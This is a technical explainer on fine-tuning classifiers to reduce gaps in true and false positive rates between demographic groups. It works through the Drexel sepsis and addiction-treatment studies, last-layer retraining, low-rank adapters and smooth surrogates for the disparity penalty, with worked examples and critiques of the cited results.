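# Fine-tuning an accurate classifier for group fairness while limiting the loss of accuracy

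## The problem, the measures and the method in outline

Fine-tuning for group fairness is a way to correct a classifier that makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. The developers first train the classifier to predict as well as it can. They then copy it and train the copy further to shrink the differences between groups, while keeping its overall performance within a set distance of the original's. Researchers at Drexel University developed this form of the method in papers from 2024 and 2025. They applied it mainly to predicting which intensive-care patients with sepsis will die and which patients will leave addiction treatment before finishing it.

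### Scores, thresholds and losses

A binary classifier sorts cases into positives and negatives, where a positive is a case of whatever the developers want to detect. In medicine that is usually a bad outcome, such as a death or a dropout. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 for each patient and flag as positive everyone whose score reaches a decision threshold. Logistic regression, the classifier in the Drexel clinical studies, multiplies each feature of the patient (age, heart rate and so on) by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

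To find the weights, the developers take past patients whose outcomes they know and choose a training loss, a number that grows as the scores get worse. An optimiser then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which for a patient with true outcome y (1 or 0) and score p equals −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. A patient who died (y = 1) adds about 0.1 if the model gave a score of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The optimiser works on the total or average over all patients, and the formula doesn't refer to groups.

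### How an accurate model comes to err more for one group

Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, imagine a college that predicts talent from the number of advanced science courses an applicant took. At well-funded suburban schools, the number helps predict talent. At poor city schools that don't offer such courses, talented and ordinary students alike have taken none. A single model trained on all applicants will mostly fit the larger group, because that group's errors make up more of the total. If suburban students are the majority, the model will rate city students lower for not taking courses their schools didn't offer.

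Their toy version pushes this to the limit. One yes/no feature matches the outcome perfectly in a group that makes up two thirds of the population, and is exactly backwards in the remaining third. The best rule that ignores group membership is to trust the feature. Its overall error is one third, which sounds like a mediocre model, but it is always right about the majority and always wrong about the minority. (Doing the opposite would double the overall error.)

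The problem also appears, in milder form, in real clinical data. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic regression to the records of 67,901 kidney patients to predict who would progress to end-stage disease. The model was right for 95% of patients, but because only about 4% progressed, a model that flagged nobody would have been right for about 96%. It caught 38% of the White patients who progressed and only 19% of the Asian patients who did, even though race and ethnicity were not among its inputs. The Asian figure is based on roughly a hundred cases, so it could easily be off by several points.

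The gap between groups can also take the form of over-flagging. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, trained four kinds of model on 366,825 episodes of outpatient medication treatment for opioid addiction to predict who would drop out early. Among patients who did not drop out, the models wrongly flagged Black patients more often than White patients, by 25 to 30 percentage points. Dropout was more common among Black patients, but only by about 7 points (60% against 53%). The models were weak predictors, which probably widened the gap in false flags. When many scores are close to the threshold, a feature with a small effect on the score can move many people across it, and race was one of the features that affected the scores.

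The measures and the method both treat the recorded outcomes as true, which is sometimes a mistake. Morgenstern and Roth give the example of using arrests as a stand-in for crime, which inflates the apparent risk of any group that the police stop more often. Fine-tuning can't correct this bias, because the error rates it equalises are calculated from the same skewed labels.

### Measuring the gap

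Two rates describe a classifier's mistakes at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the model flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it flags, and specificity is one minus the FPR. In the opioid setting, a high FPR means needless interventions and some stigma, while a low TPR means that patients about to drop out get no extra help. Lucas, Wang and colleagues (2024) give priority to the TPR for this reason in *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion*.

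Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them where they are. To judge the scores without settling on a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves.)

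Fairness measures compare such rates across a sensitive attribute, meaning the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups. Here is an invented example, with 1,000 patients in group A and 200 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives, flagged | 80 | 26 |
| Actual positives, missed | 20 | 14 |
| Actual negatives, flagged | 180 | 48 |
| Actual negatives, not flagged | 720 | 112 |
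| TPR | 80/100 = 0.80 | 26/40 = 0.65 |
| FPR | 180/900 = 0.20 | 48/160 = 0.30 |

Equalised odds is the requirement that TPR and FPR be the same in every group. This model fails it. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, measure the size of the failure by the equalised odds disparity (EOD), the average of the two absolute gaps:

EOD = ½ (|TPR_A − TPR_B| + |FPR_A − FPR_B|) = ½ (0.15 + 0.10) = 0.125

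An EOD of 0 means no disparity. Because the EOD uses absolute values, it doesn't show which group has the higher rates. Here group B does worse, with more missed cases and more false alarms. If its TPR were 0.95 instead of 0.65, the EOD would still be 0.125, but the model would flag group B more often among both actual positives and actual negatives, as in the opioid study. The two gaps are therefore worth looking at separately.

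EOD also doesn't measure how well the model performs. A model that flags nobody has an EOD of 0, and so does one changed to treat group A as badly as it now treats group B. Any method that trains on a measure like this needs something else to keep the model's performance from collapsing.

Demographic parity instead requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whatever the true outcomes. In the example, it flags 26% of A and 37% of B. If B also had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20, the model would flag 32% of B, still more than A's 26%, because positives are twice as common in B (20% against 10%). Forcing the shares to match would ignore a real difference in need.

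With the error rates equalised in that way, a flag means something different in each group, because a flagged patient in A has a 31% chance of being a true positive and a flagged patient in B has a 50% chance. Morgenstern and Roth prove that when positives are more common in one group than in another, only a perfect classifier can have equal error rates and also make predictions that mean the same thing in both groups. Choosing equalised odds, as the Drexel researchers do, therefore means deciding which kind of equality matters for the task.

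The same name can refer to different measures in different papers. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology", and EOD is an example. In the opioid study, Wang and colleagues use EOD for the larger of the two gaps, which would make the value in the example above 0.15. Chang, Wang and Yang (2024), in *Explainable AI for Fair Sepsis Mortality Predictive Model*, define EOD as a sum of squared gaps, but the value they report for their starting model, 0.068, is the average of its two gaps, 0.071 and 0.064.

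### The method in four steps

The sepsis study has the whole procedure in its simplest form.

1. Train for accuracy. The developers fit a classifier by minimising cross-entropy and nothing else. This is the performance-optimised model.
2. Copy the weights. A second model, the fair model, starts from the first one's weights (weight transfer), so at the outset the two make identical predictions.
3. Minimise the disparity penalty. The fair model trains on a new loss, the squared TPR gap between groups plus the squared FPR gap. Counts of flagged patients change in jumps and give the optimiser no slope to follow, so Wang and Yang replace the yes/no decision during training with a smooth surrogate.
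4. Keep performance within the tolerance. During step 3, some measure of overall performance may move by at most a small amount, the tolerance ε, from its value in a reference model. In the sepsis study the measure is the overall TPR and the reference is the performance-optimised model.

Here, "fair" means fair only for one attribute at a time (or a few), on one measure and at one threshold. Both 2024 clinical studies set the threshold at the point on the curve of TPR against FPR that is closest to the ideal corner, where TPR is 1 and FPR is 0.

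The Drexel papers call the procedure transfer learning, which usually means adapting a model to new data or a new task. Here the patients and the outcome stay the same and only the loss changes, so "fine-tuning" is the plainer term.

### Where it sits among other methods

Researchers sort fairness methods by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome. In-processing changes the training. Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs or thresholds, often separately for each group, without changing the model. Fine-tuning with a disparity penalty is in-processing but, like post-processing, it starts from a trained model.

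Many in-processing methods already balance accuracy against group gaps. Nakamoto and colleagues distinguish constraints, which set the most unfairness the user will accept, from penalties, which set how much accuracy the user will trade for less unfairness. Exponentiated gradient reduction, a standard method that the opioid study also tried, uses a constraint and minimises prediction error subject to a cap on the gaps. The Drexel method instead minimises the gaps subject to a cap on the change in performance. A hospital using it can decide beforehand how much sensitivity it is prepared to give up, but in the sepsis version it can't know how small the gap will end up. Wang and Yang's later version adds a target EOD for choosing among the models produced during training.

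The approach had few precedents in medicine. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022 and found two that used transfer learning to reduce bias. None of the 35 had tested its method in a working clinic. The Drexel clinical studies haven't either, because they use the records of past patients.

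### The Drexel papers and their data

Four papers present the method, all co-authored by Christopher C. Yang. The sepsis paper compares White with non-White patients and proposes a way to identify which features contributed to the gain in fairness. Its fair model cut the EOD from 0.068 to 0.008, while AUROC fell from 0.746 to 0.723. Lucas and colleagues wrote their paper with staff of the Hazelden Betty Ford Foundation, a large nonprofit addiction-treatment provider, and built one fair model for race and another for sex. Wang, Chang and Yang (2024) describe the method in general terms in *Achieving Equity via Transfer Learning with Fairness Optimization*, name it TLFO, and test it on two real-world datasets against other in-processing methods. Wang and Yang's 2025 paper extends TLFO to race and sex together, using both clinical datasets.

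The sepsis data come from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The model uses 15 features, including age, race, vital signs averaged over the first 24 hours, and standard severity scores. Chang and colleagues dropped every patient with any value outside the 2nd to 98th percentile, which presumably removed some of the sickest patients.

The addiction data come from Hazelden Betty Ford's records for 2000 to 2019 and cover 10,673 encounters with 9,369 patients. An encounter is labeled positive if it ended against staff advice or at the staff's request. The features include the usual records and patients' answers to questionnaires on topics such as motivation and living conditions.

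| | Sepsis | Substance use treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 9,349 patients | 10,673 encounters |
| Positives | 1,543 deaths | 1,524 non-completions |
| Positives, White or Caucasian | 1,251 of 7,797 (16.0%) | 1,341 of 9,571 (14.0%) |
| Positives, everyone else | 292 of 1,552 (18.8%) | 183 of 1,102 (16.6%) |

Both datasets fold every other racial group into a single category, so a gap between, say, Black and Asian patients is invisible in them.

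The bottom row matters most for reading the results because it limits how precisely anyone can measure a TPR gap. The sepsis study splits its data into five parts and tests on one at a time, which leaves about 58 non-White deaths per test, so one changed prediction moves that group's TPR by 1.7 points. The addiction study tests on a random tenth of its data, which contains about 18 non-Caucasian non-completions. One changed prediction there moves the TPR by more than 5 points and the EOD by about 0.027, compared with an EOD between races of 0.0725 before any correction. Lucas and colleagues average over ten such splits, which makes the figure more stable, but all ten draw on the same 183 encounters.

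## Starting from the accurate model's weights

In the sepsis study, Chang and colleagues copy 15 weights, one for each feature, from the performance-optimised logistic regression into the fair model. The fair model's loss contains only the disparity penalty and the limit on the overall TPR. Without a cross-entropy term, the loss does not reward the model for scoring patients who die above patients who survive, so nearly all of the model's ability to predict death has to come from the copied weights.

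### Models with no disparity and no use

A model that flags everyone and a model that flags no one both have an EOD of 0. Logistic regression can easily produce either one, because every patient gets the same score when all the feature weights are zero. An optimiser that minimises only disparity could therefore stop at one of these models.

The tolerance on the TPR excludes both extremes but still allows some useless models. Suppose the performance-optimised model flags 70% of the patients who die. A model that flags a random 70% of all patients flags the same share of those who die, treats both groups alike and has an AUROC of 0.5. A logistic regression could come close to this, and satisfy both parts of the loss, by putting all its weight on a feature unrelated to death or race.

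Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a useless model if it starts from the performance-optimised model's weights. Equal TPRs and equal FPRs put two conditions on the 15 weights, so the models with no disparity typically form a 13-dimensional surface. This surface includes useless models but also many good ones. Some of the good ones are probably close to the performance-optimised model, because its gaps are only about 7 points in TPR and 6 in FPR. The optimiser reduces the disparity in small steps and will usually reach a nearby part of the surface first. The gradient shrinks as the disparity approaches zero, so the weights then change little.

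Stopping early helps for the same reason. All points on the surface have the same disparity, so noisy or overly large steps could move the weights along it towards worse predictors without raising the penalty. Chang and colleagues give neither a learning rate nor a stopping rule, so it is hard to tell how much their result depends on either.

The starting weights would matter much less if the developers trained for accuracy and fairness together with a convex loss, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. They could, for example, add to the cross-entropy the squared difference between the two groups' average log-odds among actual positives. In logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so this penalty is the square of a linear function of the weights and is therefore convex, as is the cross-entropy. With enough steps, the optimiser would reach the same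 lowest loss from any starting weights, and copying the accurate model's weights would only save time. The squared gaps in TPR and FPR aren't convex, even with a smooth surrogate, so the final weights depend on the starting weights.

### Fine-tuning trained neural networks

Training a neural network is a non-convex problem even when accuracy is the only objective, so the random seed, which sets the initial weights, affects which of many solutions the optimiser finds. In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) studied how to correct bias in a network that is already trained. They call this "intra-processing" because it falls between in-processing and post-processing.

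Their objective is the reverse of the Drexel one. It equals the model's balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and specificity) if the bias is below 0.05, and zero otherwise. A model that flags everyone scores only 0.5 on it, so any reasonable predictor under the cap beats the trivial solutions. The catch is that the objective jumps at the cap and gives the optimiser no useful slope. They tried three ways around this:

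- Random perturbation multiplies every weight by a random number centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It repeats this many times, picks the best decision threshold each time and keeps the version with the highest objective on validation data.
- Layer-wise optimisation adjusts one layer at a time, with a search algorithm that needs no slope. Searching the whole network this way would take too long.
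- Adversarial fine-tuning trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the bias in a small batch of cases. The critic's estimate is smooth, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it. The loss is cross-entropy multiplied by a factor that stays at 1 while the estimated bias is low and grows once it gets near the cap.

They also adapted an older adversarial method and compared all four methods with three post-processing methods. They used three tabular datasets. COMPAS covers over 10,000 criminal defendants, and the task was to predict reoffending. Adult covers over 40,000 people from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict an income above $50,000. The third dataset covers over 48,000 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, and the task was to predict who would subscribe. Each starting network had ten layers of 32 units, and they gave each method about 30 minutes on each of five networks.

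Savani and colleagues found that fine-tuning clearly beat post-processing, in some cases even on the fairness measure that a post-processing method was designed for. They note that the comparison favoured fine-tuning, because their methods optimised the same objective used for scoring. All the fine-tuning methods did well on the tabular data, but keeping the bias under 0.05 on test data was harder, which they attribute to having too few rows.

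They also tested on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, where they judged adversarial fine-tuning the best of their methods. Those results are difficult to use because at least one of the published tables must contain an error. The conference version gives balanced accuracies of 0.914, 0.917 and 0.905 for adversarial fine-tuning on a task of recognising smiles. The full version gives the same three numbers for recognising young people, although the uncorrected model's score is about 0.53 in the conference version and about 0.82 in the full version.

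Their most useful result for weight transfer is how much the starting models varied when they trained the same network from ten random seeds on each dataset. In the table, a TPR difference is one group's true positive rate minus the other's. The average odds difference is like the EOD but keeps the signs, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Each entry gives a mean and a standard deviation.

| Data and attribute | TPR difference | Average odds difference | Accuracy |
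|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | −0.082 ± 0.017 | −0.084 ± 0.012 | 0.855 ± 0.002 |
| Bank, age | −0.009 ± 0.051 | 0.011 ± 0.027 | 0.901 ± 0.002 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.194 ± 0.027 | 0.138 ± 0.017 | 0.669 ± 0.006 |

Savani and colleagues say that bias varies ten times as much as accuracy. That is about right for Adult and too low for the bank data, but on COMPAS the ratio is only 3 to 5. (Another of their tables gives the accuracy of the COMPAS network as 0.641 ± 0.061, which would make accuracy vary more than bias. Perhaps one run failed.) Bias also varies more partly because accuracy averages over everyone, while a TPR for one group averages over far fewer people, so a few changed predictions move it more.

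Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can have very different gaps between groups. In the bank data, the TPR difference favoured one age group under some seeds and the other group under others. A developer who starts from an accurate network's weights therefore also starts with whatever gap that training run produced.

The same researchers looked for the weights responsible for the gap in flagging rates. For each of ten networks, they made 1,000 slightly perturbed copies, measured the gap in each, and fitted a linear model to predict the gap from the perturbations. A small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the gap, and they were different weights in each network. Such differences can arise even between networks that compute exactly the same thing, because the units within a layer are interchangeable and may be in a different order. Either way, a developer can't use one training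 run to find out which weights to correct in another.

### Training several models and choosing one

Because the gap varies so much between seeds, a developer could instead train ten accurate networks and keep the one with the smallest gap. The table allows a rough estimate of the benefit. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten networks will have a gap about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. This would reduce the average odds difference from 0.084 to about 0.066 on Adult and from 0.138 to about 0.112 on COMPAS. Getting below the cap of 0.05 would take some 400 networks on Adult, and practically no number would be enough on COMPAS. In the bank data, about nine networks in ten would already be under the cap.

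Choosing among seeds therefore reduces the gap when the gap depends mostly on the random seed rather than on the data. The selected network's gap on validation data will also be smaller than its true gap, because each measurement is partly noise and picking the smallest of ten favours networks whose gaps were underestimated.

Retraining the Drexel clinical models with a new seed wouldn't change them, because logistic regression has one best set of weights for a given dataset. In the experiments by Savani and colleagues, its accuracy and AUROC were the same to three decimals under every seed. Splitting the patients differently would produce different models.

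The models that perform nearly as well as the best one are usually called the *Rashomon set*. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examines how fair these models can be, using simple scoring systems and datasets that include Adult. The range of possible fairness values shrinks as the performance requirement gets stricter and as the models are limited to fewer features. Fine-tuning within a tolerance searches this set deliberately, but only near one accurate model. A deliberate search can find fairer models than a random one, though a very small tolerance may leave no fair model to find.

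Some evidence suggests that the seed matters less in other settings. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports the results of fine-tuning language models on the same instructions with three different seeds. The biases measured were cognitive (systematic errors of judgement), not gaps between groups. Some went from near zero under one seed to much higher under another, but on average they varied only mildly more than scores on a general knowledge test.

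### Updating only some of the weights

The sepsis model has only 15 weights, so Chang and colleagues could retrain all of them. Doing this with a large neural network can fail, because a large enough network can memorise its training data. It then has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 for every group in training, so the disparity penalty is zero and has no effect, even if the groups' error rates differ on new cases. This probably won't happen with the sepsis model, which has several thousand training patients for its 15 weights.

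Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with ResNet-18, a standard image network. It classified celebrities in CelebA photographs as blond or not, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Blond men make up about 1% of the images. When they trained the whole network with a penalty on the gaps, the larger of the two gaps was 0.000 on the training images and 0.499 on the test images.

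Starting from an accurate model doesn't guarantee fairness on new data. Mao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network without any fairness term, then fine-tuned all its weights with a fairness penalty on held-out data. This is close to the Drexel procedure, but on a much larger model. The network again became fair only on the data used for fine-tuning.

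Mao and colleagues propose freezing everything except the last layer, which has about a thousand of the network's 11 million weights. They had evidence that the earlier layers were already good enough. A normally trained network got only 27% right in its worst group. After they retrained its last layer on 428 images that showed only hair, balanced across the four combinations of gender and hair colour, it got 86% right in the worst group on other hair-only images. Ordinary training had taught the network to recognise blond hair on men too, but its last layer made poor use of this.

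Their full method replaces the last layer with a new one, trained from random weights using cross-entropy plus the penalty. The training dataset is small and has equal numbers of examples from each combination of group and label. They compared this method with simpler versions on CelebA and on UTKFace, where the task is to tell whether a person is over 35. The table shows the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps on test images, averaged over twenty runs, with weighted accuracy in brackets.

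| Part trained | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.499 (0.914) | 0.141 (0.804) |
| Last layer, no penalty | 0.327 (0.913) | 0.152 (0.793) |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.207 (0.908) | 0.104 (0.797) |
| Last layer, with penalty | 0.153 (0.901) | 0.140 (0.793) |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 0.107 (0.892) | 0.026 (0.781) |

Retraining the last layer improves fairness but lowers accuracy by about two points. Only part of the improvement comes from the penalty. On UTKFace, the penalty barely reduced the gap by itself and made a large difference only when combined with balanced data. Updating a single block of layers other than the last also avoided the overfitting, except when that block was the input layer, and an early block usually did best. The number of weights that are free to change seems to matter more than where they are.

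A last layer on top of frozen features is essentially a logistic regression, so these results are the closest neural-network equivalent of the Drexel clinical models. An important difference is that Mao and colleagues keep the accurate model's features but discard the weights that combine them, whereas Chang and colleagues copy those weights. Mao and colleagues can discard them because their loss still includes cross-entropy.

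Sulaiman (2026), in *From Data to Fair Decisions*, argues against retraining the last layer, because the earlier layers have already discarded much of the information about the input. Sulaiman instead freezes the whole accurate network, inserts a new layer just before the last one and trains only the new layer. On CelebA, the larger gap fell from 0.586 in the original network to 0.110 with last-layer retraining and 0.081 with the inserted layer, while AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.942 and 0.940, respectively. On UTKFace, the gap fell from 0.143 to 0.062 with last-layer retraining and 0.058 with the inserted layer.

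These numbers barely support the argument. The inserted layer and the frozen last layer are both linear, so together they are equivalent to a single linear layer on the same features. Retraining the last layer could therefore have produced the same classifier. The difference in results must come from the path that training took, or from chance. On CelebA it amounts to about five of the 180 blond men in the test set, and on UTKFace it is negligible.

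Low-rank adapters are another way to limit the changes. The developer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices with few weights. One of the two starts at zero, so at first the correction has no effect and the adapted network is identical to the original, much as in weight transfer. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, used adapters on an image model with 86.6 million weights. They assumed that the developer isn't allowed to see anyone's sensitive attribute, which rules out a penalty on group error rates. Instead, a compliance officer trains a separate adapter to predict the attribute and shares only that adapter. The most successful of three methods then trains the task adapter with an extra term meant to keep it unrelated to the officer's. (As printed,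 the formula for this term is smallest when the two adapters line up, which is presumably a misprint.)

With gender as the attribute, this method cut the TPR gap for recognising baldness in CelebA from 0.433 to 0.017, while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.983 to 0.986. The gap was already small in the other three tasks. It stayed at 0.042 for smiling, fell from 0.028 to 0.012 for wearing a hat, and rose from 0.070 to 0.076 for age in UTKFace. The baldness result is uncertain because CelebA has very few bald women and the original gap had a standard deviation of 0.181 over only three seeds. The starting model was also a general image model rather than an accurate classifier for the task, so the experiment shows the effect of small updates, but not of starting from an accurate model.

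In *Sparse Parameter Adaptation for Fair Model Transfer Across Domains*, Baharlouei and Ahmadi (2025) adapt a model that is already fair in one place, such as a US state, to another where labels are scarce. For linear models, they add a penalty to the loss on the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The penalty leaves many weights exactly where they were, so a user can see which ones changed. They report a better balance of fairness and accuracy on a newer version of the Adult data. Even under a convex loss, their penalty would make the final weights depend on the starting weights, because the optimiser also minimises the distance from them, whereas the sepsis loss has no such term.

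### Copied weights compared with a fresh start

Nobody appears to have tested weight transfer directly by training the same model on the same data with the same penalty, once from an accurate model's weights and once from scratch. The published comparisons between the Drexel method and other in-processing methods change both the loss and the starting weights. The sepsis loss makes little sense when training starts from random weights, so a fair test would need to include cross-entropy in the loss for both runs.

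*Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency* (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) reports two experiments that together come closest to a test, although it doesn't compare them. Both used small neural networks on the Adult data, with gender as the attribute. One trained networks from scratch with an equalised-odds penalty. The other took an accurate network and fine-tuned its last layer with the same kind of penalty. Bias is the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps, and error is 100% minus a weighted F1 score.

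| Penalty strength | From scratch: error | From scratch: bias | Fine-tuned: error | Fine-tuned: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.8% | 0.068 | 16.8% | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 0.012 | 17.4% | 0.150 |
| 0.9 | 18.7% | 0.008 | 18.8% | 0.147 |

The accurate network began with an error of 16.2% and a bias of 0.223. At every level of error, the networks trained from scratch have far less bias than the fine-tuned ones, but the two experiments differ in more than their starting weights. The networks trained from scratch used 60% of the data and could change all their weights, while fine-tuning used part of the remaining 40% and could change only the last layer. The results from scratch also have no standard deviations, so they may come from single runs. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that starting from an accurate model is harmless, at least when most of its weights stay frozen.

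Zhang and Zhou also reversed the order, fine-tuning the networks trained with the penalty on new data for accuracy alone. The bias of the fairest network rose from 0.008 to 0.186, nearly as high as that of a network trained without the penalty. For the Drexel method to work, the fairness step has to come last, and any later update for accuracy would probably undo it.

### What changes inside the sepsis model

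The model has only 15 weights, so it is possible to examine how fine-tuning changed each one. Chang and colleagues first ranked the features with SHAP, a standard method that divides each patient's score into contributions from each feature. APACHE-III, a score for the severity of acute illness, and the Charlson index, which measures chronic illness, were the two most important features both before and after fine-tuning. Age and blood oxygen became more important in the fair model. The original model depended more on diastolic than on systolic blood pressure, while the fair model depended more on systolic.

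SHAP explains predictions, not fairness, so they designed a second measure, which they call permutation fairness importance. It works as follows:

1. Take one feature, such as temperature, and shuffle its values among the patients. Each patient now has someone else's temperature, and everything else stays the same.
2. Run both models on the shuffled data and subtract the original model's EOD from the fair model's. A negative result means that the fair model is still the fairer one.
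3. Repeat the shuffle 100 times and average the results.
4. Do the same for every other feature.

Chang and colleagues take a more negative average to mean that the feature contributes more to the gain in fairness. They sort the features into four sets:

| Average EOD difference | Features | Average SHAP rank in the fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.06 | Temperature, SOFA (organ failure score) | 8.5 |
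| −0.06 to −0.05 | Gender, glucose, renal replacement therapy, systolic pressure | 10.75 |
| −0.05 to −0.04 | Blood oxygen, race, heart rate, respiratory rate | 8.5 |
| Above −0.03 | Weight, diastolic pressure, age, Charlson index, APACHE-III | 4.8 |

The bottom set includes the three features that matter most for prediction. Chang and colleagues conclude that the more a feature contributes to prediction, the less it contributes to fairness. They reason that changing the weight of an important predictor would hurt performance more than the tolerance allows, so the optimiser has to reduce the gap through the other features.

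Their own results contradict this explanation. If it were right, the weights of temperature and SOFA would have changed a lot and those of the main predictors very little. But the weights of temperature and SOFA barely changed, while the fair model put more weight on APACHE-III, the Charlson index and age.

This is probably because they read the measure backwards. Without shuffling, the difference between the two models is 0.008 − 0.068 = −0.060. Shuffling temperature barely changes the difference, so the fair model keeps its advantage without useful information about temperature. Shuffling APACHE-III brings the difference above −0.03, so at least half of the advantage disappears. In ordinary permutation importance, a feature is important if shuffling it makes the result worse. By that standard, the features that matter most for prediction also matter most for the gain in fairness, and temperature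 hardly matters.

This reading fits the changes in the weights, but it also has a weakness. Shuffling a strong predictor makes both models less accurate, and a model that predicts almost at random has only a small gap between groups. If the original model's EOD falls to 0.03 after the shuffle, the fair model's EOD can be at most 0.03 lower, whichever weights fine-tuning changed. A small difference for APACHE-III may therefore mean only that much of the original gap came from how the model used it.

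The weight on race itself was close to zero in both models. The original gap therefore came mostly from clinical features whose values, or whose relation to death, differ between White and non-White patients. Fine-tuning reduced the gap by changing the relative weights of those features. To find out which changes were responsible, one could start from the original model, replace one weight at a time with its value in the fair model, and measure the EOD after each replacement.

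## The penalty on differences between groups

During fine-tuning, the optimiser minimises a single number that combines the two gaps. For groups a and b, Wang and Yang define it as

ℓ = ½ (TPR_a − TPR_b)² + ½ (FPR_a − FPR_b)²

The sepsis study leaves out the factors of one half, which changes only the scale. Because the gaps are squared, the loss penalises large gaps more heavily than the EOD does. A model with gaps of 0.10 and 0 has the same EOD as a model with two gaps of 0.05, but twice the loss (0.005 against 0.0025), so training mostly reduces the larger gap. Squaring also means that the gradient shrinks as the gap closes. With absolute values, the gradient would stay the same size until the gap changed sign, and the optimiser would tend to overshoot.

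### Replacing the yes/no decision

A TPR is one count divided by another. A very small change to a weight usually moves no patient across the decision threshold, so the TPR stays the same and its slope is zero. When a patient does cross, the TPR jumps and has no slope at that point. Either way, the slope can't be used to decide whether to raise or lower the weight. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) leaves equalised odds out of its guarantees for this reason and covers measures based on average predictions instead.

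Wang and Yang replace the decision with a sigmoid:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

Here x is the patient's log-odds (logit) and k sets the steepness. The result is a soft flag between 0 and 1. The average soft flag among a group's actual positives stands in for that group's TPR. At k = 1, the soft flag is the model's ordinary score. As k grows, it approaches the yes/no decision.

As printed, the formula has its midpoint at log-odds of 0, a score of 0.5. Only about one in six of the sepsis patients died, so a logistic regression trained on plain cross-entropy would give few patients a score that high, and the threshold in use must be lower. The developers therefore need to subtract the threshold's log-odds from x first, so that the penalty acts on the gap between groups at the threshold in use.

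This example has four patients, all actual positives, two in each group. Their log-odds are measured from the threshold. The slope in the table, k·s·(1 − s), is the rate at which the soft flag s changes with the log-odds.

| Group | Log-odds | Soft flag, k = 5 | Slope, k = 5 | Soft flag, k = 20 | Slope, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.993 | 0.03 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.731 | 0.98 | 0.982 | 0.35 |
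| B | 0.4 | 0.881 | 0.52 | 1.000 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.182 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The model flags both patients in A and one of the two in B, so the true TPR gap is 0.50. At k = 5 the average soft flags are 0.862 and 0.532, a gap of 0.33. At k = 20 they are 0.991 and 0.501, a gap of 0.49. (At k = 1 the gap would be only 0.13.)

A larger k measures the gap better but leaves a smaller gradient for reducing it. For the last patient in the table, whom the model misses, the slope falls from 0.75 at k = 5 to 0.05 at k = 20, and would be about 0.000015 at k = 50. Small gradients alone needn't stop the model from learning, because Wang and Yang use Adam, an optimiser that scales its steps to the recent size of the gradient. The bigger problem is that fewer patients determine the gradient's direction. The patient with the largest slope accounts for 43% of the total at k = 5 and 86% at k = 20.

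At k = 20, the steepest way to close the gap is to lower the score of A's borderline patient until both groups have a TPR of 0.50. This is the wrong patient to change, because the model already flags them correctly. Closing the gap reduces the penalty equally whether A gets worse or B gets better. Wang and Yang don't say which k they used.

For logistic regression, the gradient is easy to write down. For the weight on feature x_j, the slope of the squared TPR gap is

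2 × gap × (average of slope × x_j in A − average of slope × x_j in B)

with both averages over actual positives. The feature weights that change most are therefore those on features that differ between the two groups' borderline patients. Patients far from the threshold hardly count.

Other smooth steps work similarly. *APFEx* (2025) uses either a scaled hyperbolic tangent or a straight ramp clipped at 0 and 1. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) rounds the corners of such a ramp so that its slope is never zero.

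### Closing the surrogate gap without changing a decision

Halving all four log-odds in the example doesn't change which patients the model flags, but it reduces the surrogate gap at k = 5 from 0.33 to 0.25. Shrinking the log-odds further would bring the surrogate gap arbitrarily close to zero, while the true gap stayed at 0.50.

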